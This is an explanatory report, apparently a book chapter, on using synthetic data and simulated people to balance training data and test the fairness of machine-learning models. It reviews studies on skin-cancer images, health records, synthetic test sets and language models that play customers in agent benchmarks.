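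SMOTE, a widely used method from 2002, creates a new record by picking an existing record and one of its nearest neighbours, then choosing a random point on the line between them. If one patient is 50 with a blood pressure of 140 and the other is 60 with a blood pressure of 160, a point 30% of the way along is a patient aged 53 with a blood pressure of 146. SMOTE cannot produce a patient outside the range of the real ones, and it can produce an unrealistic one if the two real patients belong to different types.

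In conditional generation, a generator learns how records vary within each combination of group and outcome, and the developer then requests records from a chosen combination, such as 500 women with high incomes. The quality of these records depends on how well the generator has learned that group, and generators tend to reproduce small groups less accurately.

The number of extra records depends on what the developer wants to balance. Suppose a data set has 2,000 men, 30% of whom have high incomes, and 1,000 women, 10% of whom do.

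| Goal | Generated records needed |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 1,000 |
| The same share of high earners among women as among men | 286 |
| Equal numbers in all four combinations of sex and income | 2,600 |

Meeting the second or third goal also removes the income gap from the data, so it changes how the data represent the world as well as how many women they contain.

*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compared these strategies on four financial and census data sets, using five methods of generating records. Matching the share of favourable outcomes gave the best fairness results. It also usually needed the fewest generated records, which reduces the risk of adding unrealistic ones. Overall accuracy tended to fall. Of the five methods, one based on decision trees worked best in most cases, and SMOTE did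 about as well as the neural networks.

Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, found even less benefit from complex generators. They balanced the numbers of men and women in records of German loans and of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Most differences between adding synthetic records and simply discarding some of the men's records were not statistically significant, and the neural generators had no clear advantage over SMOTE. But SMOTE did badly on the Berkeley data, raising the demographic parity difference from 0.18 to 0.40.

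### Who gains and who loses

Medical trials show why developers need to report results for each group. In *DermDiff*, Munia and Imran (2025) tried to improve skin cancer detection on darker skin. They further trained Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on a few thousand images of skin tumours. They then used it to generate 60,000 images, 10,000 for each combination of three skin tones and two diagnoses (benign or malignant).

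The table gives the AUROC on real images for classifiers trained on one of two collections of real images, Fitzpatrick17k or ISIC, or on a mix of real and generated images.

| Test images | Skin tone | Fitzpatrick17k | ISIC | Real and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Dermatology Images | Lighter | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Diverse Dermatology Images | Darker | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Atlas, ordinary photographs | Lighter | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
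| Atlas, ordinary photographs | Darker | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Atlas, magnified images | Lighter | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Atlas, magnified images | Darker | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ISIC 2018 | Lighter | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| ISIC 2018 | Brown | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

Scores for darker skin rose in all three comparisons, but scores for lighter skin fell on three of the four test sets. On the ISIC 2018 images, the classifier trained with generated data did much worse than one trained on ISIC's own images, which resemble the test images. Even the improved score of 0.58 for darker skin is not far above what guessing would achieve.

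Only the first test set came with skin tones labelled by its creators. For the others, Munia and Imran classified skin tone with their own software. In the set where they could check its accuracy, different versions of the software correctly identified only 40% to 57% of darker skin. Some of the apparent gains and losses on the other sets may therefore be attributed to the wrong group.

Ktena and colleagues took a similar approach with tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). They trained diffusion models to produce images for a chosen sex or racial group and used these images to balance the training data. They found that this could make classifiers fairer when the test data differed from the training data.

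Language models can do the same for tables of health records. In *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data*, Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024) built training sets of 1,000 white patients and 100 patients from one minority group. They prompted GPT-4-Turbo with 20 real records from the minority group to generate more, which they added to the training set. For comparison, they also tried giving the minority group more weight, training a separate model for it, and using SMOTE. Adding the generated records gave the highest AUROC in 13 of 17 comparisons.

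In hospital records, most improvements were tiny, and the largest was 0.026. In the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US study of heart disease, the effects were larger but varied by group.

| Group | Condition predicted | No extra records | Best of the three standard methods | With GPT-4-Turbo records for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | Coronary heart disease | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.790 |
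| Hispanic | Cardiovascular disease | 0.687 | 0.676 | 0.731 |
| Hispanic | Heart failure | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.869 |
| Black | Coronary heart disease | 0.603 | 0.596 | 0.579 |
| Black | Cardiovascular disease | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.617 |
| Black | Heart failure | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.616 |
| Asian | Coronary heart disease | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.687 |
| Asian | Cardiovascular disease | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.777 |

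For every condition, predictions improved for Hispanic participants and got worse for Black participants. The model was already more accurate for Hispanic participants, so using generated records for both groups would have widened the gap between them, from 0.075 to 0.211 for coronary heart disease.

These figures are uncertain because the study had only 111 Asian, 170 Black and 215 Hispanic participants. After 100 people from each group went into training, at most 11, 70 and 115 remained for testing, and only about five of those 70 Black participants developed heart failure. Smolyak and colleagues averaged results over 25 repetitions, but every repetition drew on the same small groups of participants.

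Asking for records from a particular group added little. In 14 of the 17 comparisons, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01 when the researchers used a prompt that named no group and took its examples from the whole data set. In the hospital data, the records that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for Black patients were no closer to those of real Black patients than to those of real white patients. The gains therefore probably came from general medical patterns or from having more records, not from representing each group accurately.

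*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) also found inconsistent effects when it tested 12 fairness methods, including SMOTE, alone and in combination. When the researchers planted a known bias in artificial records, the method designed for that bias usually reduced it. When they predicted strokes in real patients with an irregular heartbeat, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made the results worse. Developers seldom know which bias is present in real data, so success on planted biases gives them little help in choosing a method.

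### When the model learns to spot the generated images

Generated records can also create a new shortcut. Suppose 950 of 1,000 men in a set of real photographs are smiling, but 50 of 1,000 women are. A developer balances the set by adding 900 generated images of smiling women and 900 of unsmiling men.

| Images of women | Smiling | Not smiling | Share smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50 | 950 | 5% |
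| Generated | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 950 | 950 | 50% |

Half of the women in the training data now smile, but a model that can recognise generated images can still do well in training without looking at mouths. It can learn that generated women smile and real women do not. In use, where all the women are real, it would then label every one of them as not smiling.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that if the original data are unbalanced and generated images differ from real ones, no choice of added images removes this kind of link completely. Generated images do differ, because diffusion models leave detectable traces in them. The team therefore trains the model first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones, without mixing the two. Across three image collections, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 20% over the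 best earlier methods.

The second stage can bring the original bias back, because the real photographs are still unbalanced. Qraitem and colleagues therefore combine this stage with methods such as reweighting.

### What a generator can know about people it has not seen

A generator that learns from 20 people can produce 10,000 records, but those records contain no more information about the group than the original 20 did. Suppose 30% of the group has an illness, but by chance only 4 of the 20 people do. The generator learns a rate of 20% and reproduces it across the 10,000 records. An analyst who treated the records as real people would calculate a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, although the estimate is 10 points too low.

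Rare features can be missing from the training data altogether. If 5% of a group has a certain symptom and the data includes 20 randomly chosen people from that group, there is a 36% chance that none of them has it. A generator that learns only from this data would then have no basis for producing the symptom, however many records it makes.

Such a generator can still improve a classifier. The added records give the group more weight in training, and the small variations between them can stop the classifier from memorising the 20 originals. A generator trained on everyone can also apply patterns from the majority to the minority. This helps if the groups are alike in the relevant respect, but a classifier trained on all the real records could often learn the same patterns directly.

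New variety has to come from outside the original data. Stable Diffusion had been trained on about 400 million captioned images, including many of people with darker skin, before Munia and Imran trained it on images of skin tumours. GPT-4-Turbo had been trained on medical text. A simulator's developer can enter facts from published research. The benefit depends on whether this outside information is correct for the rare group. A general image generator may be able to depict dark skin but not how melanoma looks on it, and language models often describe patients according to stereotypes.

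This explains why results vary so much between groups. It also means that a developer needs real cases from a group to check whether what the model learned from other groups is right for that one, even if there are too few of these cases to train on.

### Diversity-washing and the people who are hard to reach

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term diversity-washing for synthetic data that only superficially answer criticism of an unrepresentative data set. One of their examples is FaceSynthetics, a collection of 100,000 artificial faces that Microsoft generated from 3D scans of 511 people. Only 30 of those people were Black men, and several other groups, including Black women and Arab, Indian and Hispanic men and women, were even smaller.

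If the software used every scan equally often, about 5,900 of the faces would be of Black men, with nearly 200 made from each scan. The software varies hair, expression and clothing, but the published details include little about how it chooses these features or how common they are among real people. The collection can therefore have the right number of faces from a group but too little of the group's real variety.

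Their main example is a test of facial recognition systems for which one of them had created synthetic data sets. When the commercial software used for one of these sets was first configured to choose race at random, it generated equal numbers of men and women, but most of the faces were white. The software had no variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. A user who checked only the balance between the sexes would have thought the set was diverse.

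Whitney and Norman worry that such data could make a harmful technology look acceptable. Police or judges who hear that a developer tested a facial recognition system on a diverse set of faces may trust it more than they should. Synthetic faces also let a company avoid asking people for consent, which is one of the few ways those people can influence how it uses their data. Whitney and Norman base their argument on how these collections were made, and do not establish how many more mistakes a system trained on them would make. The skin cancer results show that generated images can sometimes help the group they depict.

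Supporters of synthetic data reply that the alternative is often no data at all. Ronval and colleagues note that in most applications nobody can go back and sample more people from the minority group. Some groups will always be small. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a community of a million has about ten patients, so researchers cannot recruit a thousand from it.

Many other groups are missing for reasons that can change, but not fast enough for a patient who needs a diagnosis this year. *Synthetic Data and Health Equity* (Gallon, 2024) lists recruitment in only a few places, unequal access to digital health services, and mistrust among people who feel that researchers treat them as a commodity. In 1985, a US government report described health data on Hispanic, Asian American and Native American people as limited or missing. All of Us, a national research programme that began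 in 2015 and emphasises earning trust, had gathered data from nearly half a million people by 2024, about half its goal.

Gallon worries that quick synthetic data will replace this slow work. Surveys and interviews take time, but unlike generated records, they give researchers a chance to learn what a community needs and earn its trust. Collection can be faster when a company has a reason to act. Rolf and colleagues note that after a 2018 audit exposed high error rates for some groups in commercial face analysis, companies gathered more data on those groups, which often raised overall accuracy too.

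Synthetic records are easiest to defend when they are temporary, developers are also trying to reach the group they represent, and a test on real members of that group has already shown a benefit. Developers should also publish the number of real people behind the records. Someone deciding whether to trust a face recognition system learns more from knowing that its Black male faces came from 30 scans than from knowing that the collection has 100,000 faces.

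## Synthetic test sets: when they help and when they mislead

A developer who has too few real cases from a group for training usually has too few for testing. A generator can supply thousands of extra test cases, which will make the score look precise. But the score measures performance on the generated cases, and the system may make more errors on real members of the group.

### How a test can hide a gap

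The accuracy that a test reports for a group equals the group's true accuracy plus a measurement error. Comparing two groups therefore gives

measured gap = true gap + (error for group A − error for group B)

Suppose a model is right for 92% of group A and 80% of group B. The table shows the results four synthetic test sets might give.

| Synthetic test set | Measured accuracy, A | Measured accuracy, B | Measured gap |
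|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for both groups | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Cases from B too typical | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Cases from both groups too hard | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Cases from B badly made | 92% | 70% | 22 points |

A generator hides the gap if it produces too few unusual cases from group B. Say 70% of the group's patients have typical symptoms, and the model is right for 92% of them. The other 30% have unusual symptoms, and the model is right for 52% of them. Its accuracy for the group is 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 52% = 80%. If only 5% of the generated patients have unusual symptoms, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. Mode dropping and strong guidance can both reduce the share of unusual cases.

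When the synthetic cases are too hard by the same amount for both groups, the test underestimates both accuracies but still measures the gap between them correctly, because the errors cancel. A crude simulator can therefore still be useful for comparing groups. The same equation applies to simulated users and pedestrians.

Generating more cases narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure of 90% but does not correct the error. Bi and colleagues cite research that found "severely miscalibrated" intervals when analysts treated synthetic data as real.

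Accuracy measured on a group's synthetic cases cannot differ from the true accuracy for that group by more than the total variation distance between its real and synthetic cases, labels included. In the example that distance is 0.25, so measured accuracy could have been off by as much as 25 points. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* derives a related limit from how differently a model performs on real and generated cases in each small region of the data. A developer needs real cases from the group to calculate either limit.

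### Why one generator should not supply both training and test data

The problem gets worse if the model was also trained on the generator's output. Suppose the developer retrains the model on that output, in which only 5% of group B's patients have unusual symptoms. The new model gets slightly better at typical cases and much worse at unusual ones, because its training data included so few of them.

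| Model | Typical cases in B | Unusual cases in B | True accuracy for B | Accuracy on the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 92% | 52% | 80% | 90% |
| Trained on the generator's output | 94% | 30% | 75% | 91% |

The second model is about five points worse for real patients, but it scores a point higher on the synthetic test. A developer who used the synthetic score to choose between the models would pick the wrong one.

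Using a second generator for the test helps only if the two have different faults. If both learned from the same hospital's records, neither can produce a kind of patient that the hospital never saw.

### Few real cases or many synthetic ones

Real test cases have the opposite weakness. They are free of the generator's faults, but a small number of them gives an unreliable score. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n randomly chosen cases is

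√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points on 25 real cases and 2 points on 400. With 25 cases, the score could easily be anywhere from 64% to 96%, so 25 cases are too few to distinguish this model from one that is right 92% of the time.

A very large synthetic test has almost no sampling error, but it may have a constant bias. The table shows how many real cases it would take to get an estimate as accurate, on average, as a synthetic one with a given bias.

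| Bias of the synthetic estimate | Equally accurate number of real cases |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 8 points | 25 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |
| 1 point | 1,600 |

A synthetic estimate therefore has to be more accurate than the estimate from real patients, whose error tends to shrink as the number of patients grows. A generator with a bias of 5 points would help a hospital that has 25 patients from a group but mislead one that has 400.

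Sampling error in a real test is also easier to estimate than a generator's bias. A developer can calculate the test's standard error from its own results, but needs real cases to measure the generator's bias, and with 25 cases can measure it only to within about 8 points.

### 3S Testing

Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, argue that synthetic cases can win this trade-off even when they come from the small real test set itself. Their method, 3S Testing, has four steps:

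1. Train a conditional generator on the whole real test set.
2. Generate as many cases for each small group as the largest group has.
3. Score the finished model on the generated cases.
4. Repeat with several generators, each trained separately. The average score is the estimate, and two standard deviations on either side give an interval.

The team tried the method on five data sets, covering census incomes, Covid-19 patients in Brazil, seriously ill hospital patients, bank customers and drug use. The groups were racial or ethnic in four of them and based on employment status in the bank data. To find each model's true performance, the researchers scored it on a much larger set of real records. In the split they describe, the test set had 2,100 records and this reference set had 19,600.

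Estimates for small groups based on synthetic data were generally closer to the reference than estimates from the real test set. For intersectional groups, such as young women or Black men, the average error was 11.90 percentage points with 3S and 20.29 with real test data alone.

That is a reduction of about 41%, but an error of nearly 12 points could still hide the whole gap in the earlier example. The comparison also left out combinations with fewer than 100 real cases. With 100 cases, chance alone makes a real test wrong by an average of at most 4 points, so sampling error cannot explain most of the 20.29-point error. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having more cases.

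The choice of generator greatly affects the error in estimated accuracy. The researchers compared three types of generator with the same training settings, using racial groups of different sizes. The table gives the error in percentage points.

| Group's share of the records | CTGAN | Normalising flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
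| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

CTGAN, which the team used for its main results, did very well for the smallest groups and badly for the group with 9% of the records. A test set of 2,100 would include about 190 real cases from that group, and an accuracy of 80% measured on them would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. For this group, the real test set would probably have been much better than the synthetic one.

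An overall fidelity score gave little indication of such differences. On one common measure of the distance between real and synthetic data, CTGAN scored 0.03 and the normalising flow 0.09. Both scores look small, but the flow's error for the largest group was more than 50 times CTGAN's.

### What a generator borrows from the majority

Synthetic cases can be more accurate than the real ones behind them because the generator can apply patterns from the whole data set to the small group. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator adds no new information.

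A calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a model is right for 95% of people under 60 and 70% of people over 60, in both group A and group B. In group B, 60% of people are over 60, so the model is right for 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% of the group. The developer has 25 real cases from group B and thousands from group A.

Scoring the 25 cases directly gives a standard error of 8 points. The developer could instead take the accuracy for each age band from group A and use the 25 cases only to estimate the share of group B that is over 60. The standard error then falls to about 2.5 points, as low as if the developer had scored more than 250 real cases directly.

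The saving depends on the assumption that age affects accuracy equally in both groups. If the model is right for only 50% of older people in group B, its true accuracy for the group is 68%, but the borrowed estimate is still 80%, with the same small standard error. Borrowing therefore works best when the model behaves similarly for both groups, whereas a fairness test is meant to detect differences between them.

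Training several generators gives some protection. Across the five data sets, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than conventional intervals from the real test set and contained the reference accuracy more often. For groups with fewer than ten real cases, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data when intervals are this wide.

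But the spread between generators reveals only the errors that differ from one generator to another. All ten have the same design and learn from the same records, so they can share a fault. If they all make group B too typical, they will all give a figure of 90%.

Another limitation is that the reference records came from the same source as the test set. The experiments show that 3S can predict a model's score on more records of the same kind, but they cannot show that those records represent the people the model will serve or that the labels are right.

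In one experiment, Van Breugel and colleagues used outside data to estimate how accurate models trained on US prostate cancer patients would be for patients in the UK. They trained their synthetic data generator on US records but gave it the UK distribution of up to four characteristics, such as age. Across seven types of model, the estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 points when they used the models' scores on US patients as the estimates. Knowing only one UK characteristic was not enough for a good estimate.

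This is stronger evidence because the correct answers came from real British patients. However, it covers a whole country's patients rather than a minority group. The team also resampled both data sets so that half the patients died, although 94% of the original US patients survived. In a similar test from southern to northern Brazil, the average error was 4.5 points, but the error for a neural network was 17.8 points.

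### Later tests on hospital data

Another research team has since tested the idea on intensive care records, chest scans and X-rays. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues used two US collections of intensive care records, eICU and MIMIC-III. They divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and tested models that predict death or a stay of more than three days.

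In each group, 80% of the real patients served as the reference and the other 20% as a small real test. The table shows the average error in AUROC and how often a synthetic test came closer to the reference than the small real one. The improved generator is the standard one, TimeAutoDiff, with added penalties that push its output towards the real distribution.

| Records and prediction | Error, small real test | Error, improved generator | Groups where improved generator was closer | Groups where standard generator was closer |
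|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% | 48% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% | 44% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% | 68% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% | 72% |

Synthetic test sets from the improved generator were better than the real test set in most groups, though the real test set was better in 16% to 28% of them. With the standard generator on eICU, the real test set was at least as good as the synthetic one in more than half the groups.

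The comparison gives the synthetic data an advantage, because both generators were trained on all the real patients in each group, including the reference patients. That is five times as many patients as the small real test contained, so a hospital with only the small test could not train such a generator. 3S had a harder task because its generator was trained only on the test set.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that synthetic data can work well for training but less well for testing. With a third generator, TimeDiff, training on synthetic eICU patients changed a death-prediction model's AUROC by only 0.003, but testing on them changed it by 0.019. They explain that generators smooth the data, averaging out rare patterns. A model can adapt to this smoothing during training but not during testing.

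The same team's study of chest scans shows the moving target directly. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that detect Covid-19 in CT images. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Real test images in the group | Average error, real test | Average error, synthetic test |
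|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic test was more than twice as accurate for the small groups and less than half as accurate for the large ones. It also ranked the groups from best to worst served in the same order as the reference, which the small real test did not. A developer could use such a ranking to decide where to collect more real cases.

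The threshold of 1,500 images is only about 17 patients' worth, because each image is one slice of a scan and the small test had about 90 slices per patient. A hospital with several dozen patients in a group might therefore do better with real scans. Ibrahim and colleagues say the threshold will differ for other generators.

The synthetic groups may also have represented the real ones poorly. A separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 37% of the generated scans, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. Age may be hard to see in a CT slice, or the generator may have failed to depict it. The team also drew the reference and the small real test from a pool in which about 72% of the images had been used to train the generator.

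Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, designed a generator that can produce chest X-rays for combinations of age, sex and race missing from its training data. It encodes the three attributes separately and then combines them, so it can draw on other older people, other women and other Asian patients to depict an older Asian woman. In the training data, each of the rarest combinations had only 26 to 48 patients.

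Testing a classifier on the generated images reduced the error in estimates of its performance on rare demographic combinations. Two radiologists who did not know which generator had made each image also gave CompDiff the highest average realism scores on combinations absent from its training data. But a method that builds a group from its separate attributes will miss anything specific to the combination, such as a disease that looks different only in older Asian women.

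Sometimes a developer has enough cases for a fairness test but does not know which demographic group each person belongs to. Bank records, for example, may lack this information. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses outside data to build a synthetic test set that includes demographic details, and the resulting fairness measures closely matched those from real data. A bank could rely on such a test set only if the outside data describe people like its own customers.

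### Two ways to make a test for skin images

Skin imaging is an obvious use for synthetic tests because public collections contain few images of dark skin. Two projects made synthetic images, one by simulating skin and the other by prompting a diffusion model for each skin type.

*S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) describes an anatomy-based skin simulator built by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulator builds a three-dimensional block of skin with three layers, blood vessels, hair and a lesion that grows cell by cell, then calculates how light travels through the block. The user controls skin colour by setting the amount of melanosomes, the particles that contain the pigment melanin.

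The scientists trained a model to outline skin lesions using real images, then tested it on nearly 20,000 simulated images in which they varied chosen properties. The model did worse on darker skin, irregular lesions and skin with more blood. They then compared real and simulated images on the three properties they could measure in both. In both kinds of image, the model's outlines were more accurate for lighter skin, rounder lesions and smaller lesions, though its scores were lower overall on the simulated images.

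A comparison between skin tones can still be useful when scores are lower, provided the simulated images are too hard by the same amount for each tone. S-SYNTH's validation supports the direction of the skin-tone gap but not its size. The simulator also does not model any particular disease, so it cannot be used to test whether a classifier recognises melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, on dark skin.

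Even the comparison with real images depends on an estimate, because the researchers had to infer patients' skin tone from the pixels. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (Benčević, Šojo and Galić, 2025) used S-SYNTH to test such estimates. This is a good use for a simulator because the true melanin content of every simulated image is known.

Benčević and colleagues' most reliable pixel-based method had a correlation of 0.71 with melanin content. Melanin explained 50% of the variation in the method's estimates, and melanin and lighting conditions together explained 72%. When they converted the estimates to Fitzpatrick types, a six-step scale from very fair to deeply pigmented skin, average accuracy across the types was only 29%, though many of the errors were between neighbouring types. A neural network trained on simulated images reached an average accuracy of 72%, but they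 did not verify it on real images.

Putting people in the wrong group tends to shrink the measured accuracy gap between groups. If the true accuracies are 92% and 80%, and a quarter of the people in each group really belong to the other, the measured accuracies will be 89% and 83%. The gap falls from 12 points to 6, even with no errors in the images or the diagnoses.

A generator that does not depict the requested skin type causes the same problem. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 images from the public ISIC archive. They then requested 81,600 melanoma images, 850 for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type. The images did not become steadily darker from skin type I to type VI.

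A generator that ignored skin type would give every group the same kind of image, so the measured gap would be close to zero however biased the classifier was. Watanabe and colleagues reply that real images in their comparison set did not darken steadily either, because lighting and camera settings affect brightness. They also found that a separate model recognised skin type more often in the synthetic images than in real ones, for every type except I. The synthetic images therefore probably carry some information about skin type, but images that are easier to recognise may also be too typical.

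The researchers tested three published melanoma classifiers on the synthetic images and on real ones. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the share of melanomas detected.

| Classifier | Sex gap, synthetic | Sex gap, real | Skin-type gap, synthetic | Skin-type gap, real | Worst-served skin type, synthetic | Worst-served skin type, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
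| DeepGuide | 1.1 points | 6.2 points | 3.3 points | 17.3 points | IV | I |
| MelaNet | 1.2 points | 8.8 points | 13.2 points | 34.0 points | IV | V |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 9.9 points | 15.7 points | 13.1 points | 14.8 points | IV | I |

The synthetic test correctly identified which sex each classifier served worse. For skin type, it identified neither the best-served nor the worst-served type for any of the three classifiers. It also understated every gap in the table. For age, the synthetic gap was smaller for two classifiers and slightly larger for DeepGuide.

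These differences could change which model a developer chooses. MelaNet and SkinLesionDensenet look almost equally fair across skin types in the synthetic test, but in the real one MelaNet's gap is more than twice as large. The paper describes MelaNet as the fairest on skin type, although its gap was the largest of the three in both tests. DeepGuide's small synthetic gap is weak evidence of fairness, because it detected only 3% to 6% of the synthetic melanomas in each skin-type group.

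Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such tests are most reliable when the generator and the classifier are trained on data from the same distribution. Two of the three classifiers were trained on ISIC images, as was the generator. Matching the data avoids penalising a classifier for an unfamiliar style of image, but it makes it harder to discover what the shared archive lacks.

The synthetic images were least faithful for the groups with the least training data. On a standard measure of distance from real images, images of 10-year-olds, who made up 0.35% of the training data, scored 40.6, while images of 60-year-olds, who made up 12.5%, scored 25.7. Part of this difference may come from the measure itself, which tends to be higher when there are few images to compare.

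Every synthetic image was also meant to show melanoma, so the test could not measure false alarms. A classifier that called everything melanoma would have scored 100% for every group. S-SYNTH, by contrast, gives precise control over skin colour but does not model disease, so neither project can fully test a melanoma classifier on dark skin.

The real test is also an uncertain standard here. The three classifiers scored 12.5%, 31.25% and 68.75% on real type I skin, all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the set had only 16 such melanomas, or a small multiple of 16. MelaNet's score of 34.78% for type V matches 8 correct answers out of 23. If the set had 16 type I and 23 type V melanomas, MelaNet's 34-point gap between the two types has a standard error of about 15 points. The synthetic test may have hidden a large gap, or the real test may have exaggerated a modest one. Finding out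 which would require more real images of melanoma from the rarer skin types.

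## Simulated people: users, survey respondents and pedestrians

Test records alone are not enough to test a customer service agent or a self-driving car, because both have to deal with people who respond and move. Developers therefore often simulate those people. A language model can play a customer or answer a survey, and a driving simulator can send animated pedestrians across a road. These simulated people can misrepresent a group through their behaviour, even when their number and appearance are right.

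### Language models that play customers

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up an order and changing it. τ-Bench, a widely used test of agents, gives the agent access to an online shop's database. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and tells the customer everything the task requires.

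Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave the same instructions to real people. They first ran each of the shop's tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and grouped the tasks by number of successful runs, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each of the six groups, so the 18 selected tasks had an average success rate of 50% with simulated customers. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

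The American participants were white people who said they mostly speak Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Each group combined one age band with one dialect or country, and most groups had about 40 people.

| Participants | Success with real people | Overestimate by simulated customers | Calibration error |
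|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 10.6 points | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | −2.1 points | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 16.6 points | 20.5 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 0.8 points | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 9.0 points | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 |
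| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 |

The simulated customers gave an almost correct average success rate for speakers of Standard American English, but one that was much too high for AAVE speakers. A shop that relied on the simulation would expect half of all requests to succeed, and would not learn that the real rate for AAVE speakers was about two in five.

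The last column measures how far simulated and real results differ at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ (share of conversations at a level) × |success with real people − success with simulated people|

Suppose a test has equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. Simulated customers succeed at 20% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones, while real customers succeed at 40% and 60%. Both averages are 50% because the errors cancel, but the calibration error is 20 points. Similar cancellation explains why speakers of Standard American English have a calibration error of 11.7 even though their average is almost right. Among all the Americans, 30.8% of attempts at tasks that had never succeeded with simulated customers were successful, compared with only 39.0% of attempts at tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

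Some of this error comes from the study's design. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks failed only by chance. The small sample adds more error. With 40 people and 160 conversations, even a perfect simulation would show a calibration error of between 4 and 5 points by chance. But every group faced the same 18 tasks, so neither problem explains why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers.

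The gap in success between the two dialects was also statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The size of the gap among older people is less certain because the study had only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. The design cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race, since all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the others were white. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

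Differences between the conversations may partly explain the mismatch. Simulated customers used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39% of their turns, twice as often as real people, and they asked questions nearly twice as often. They also seemed to follow their instructions more precisely. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with real ones. Most of the other failures with real people began with the customer, who might misunderstand the task or leave something out. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and neglect its ability to handle unclear requests.

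Telling the simulated customers to be less polite cut the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving them a name and a city from one country cut the error by 7.9 points for Indians, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed it for Nigerians. A prompt that improves the simulation of one group therefore needs to be checked against real people from every other group.

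The agent's success rate also depends on which language model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the two dialects.

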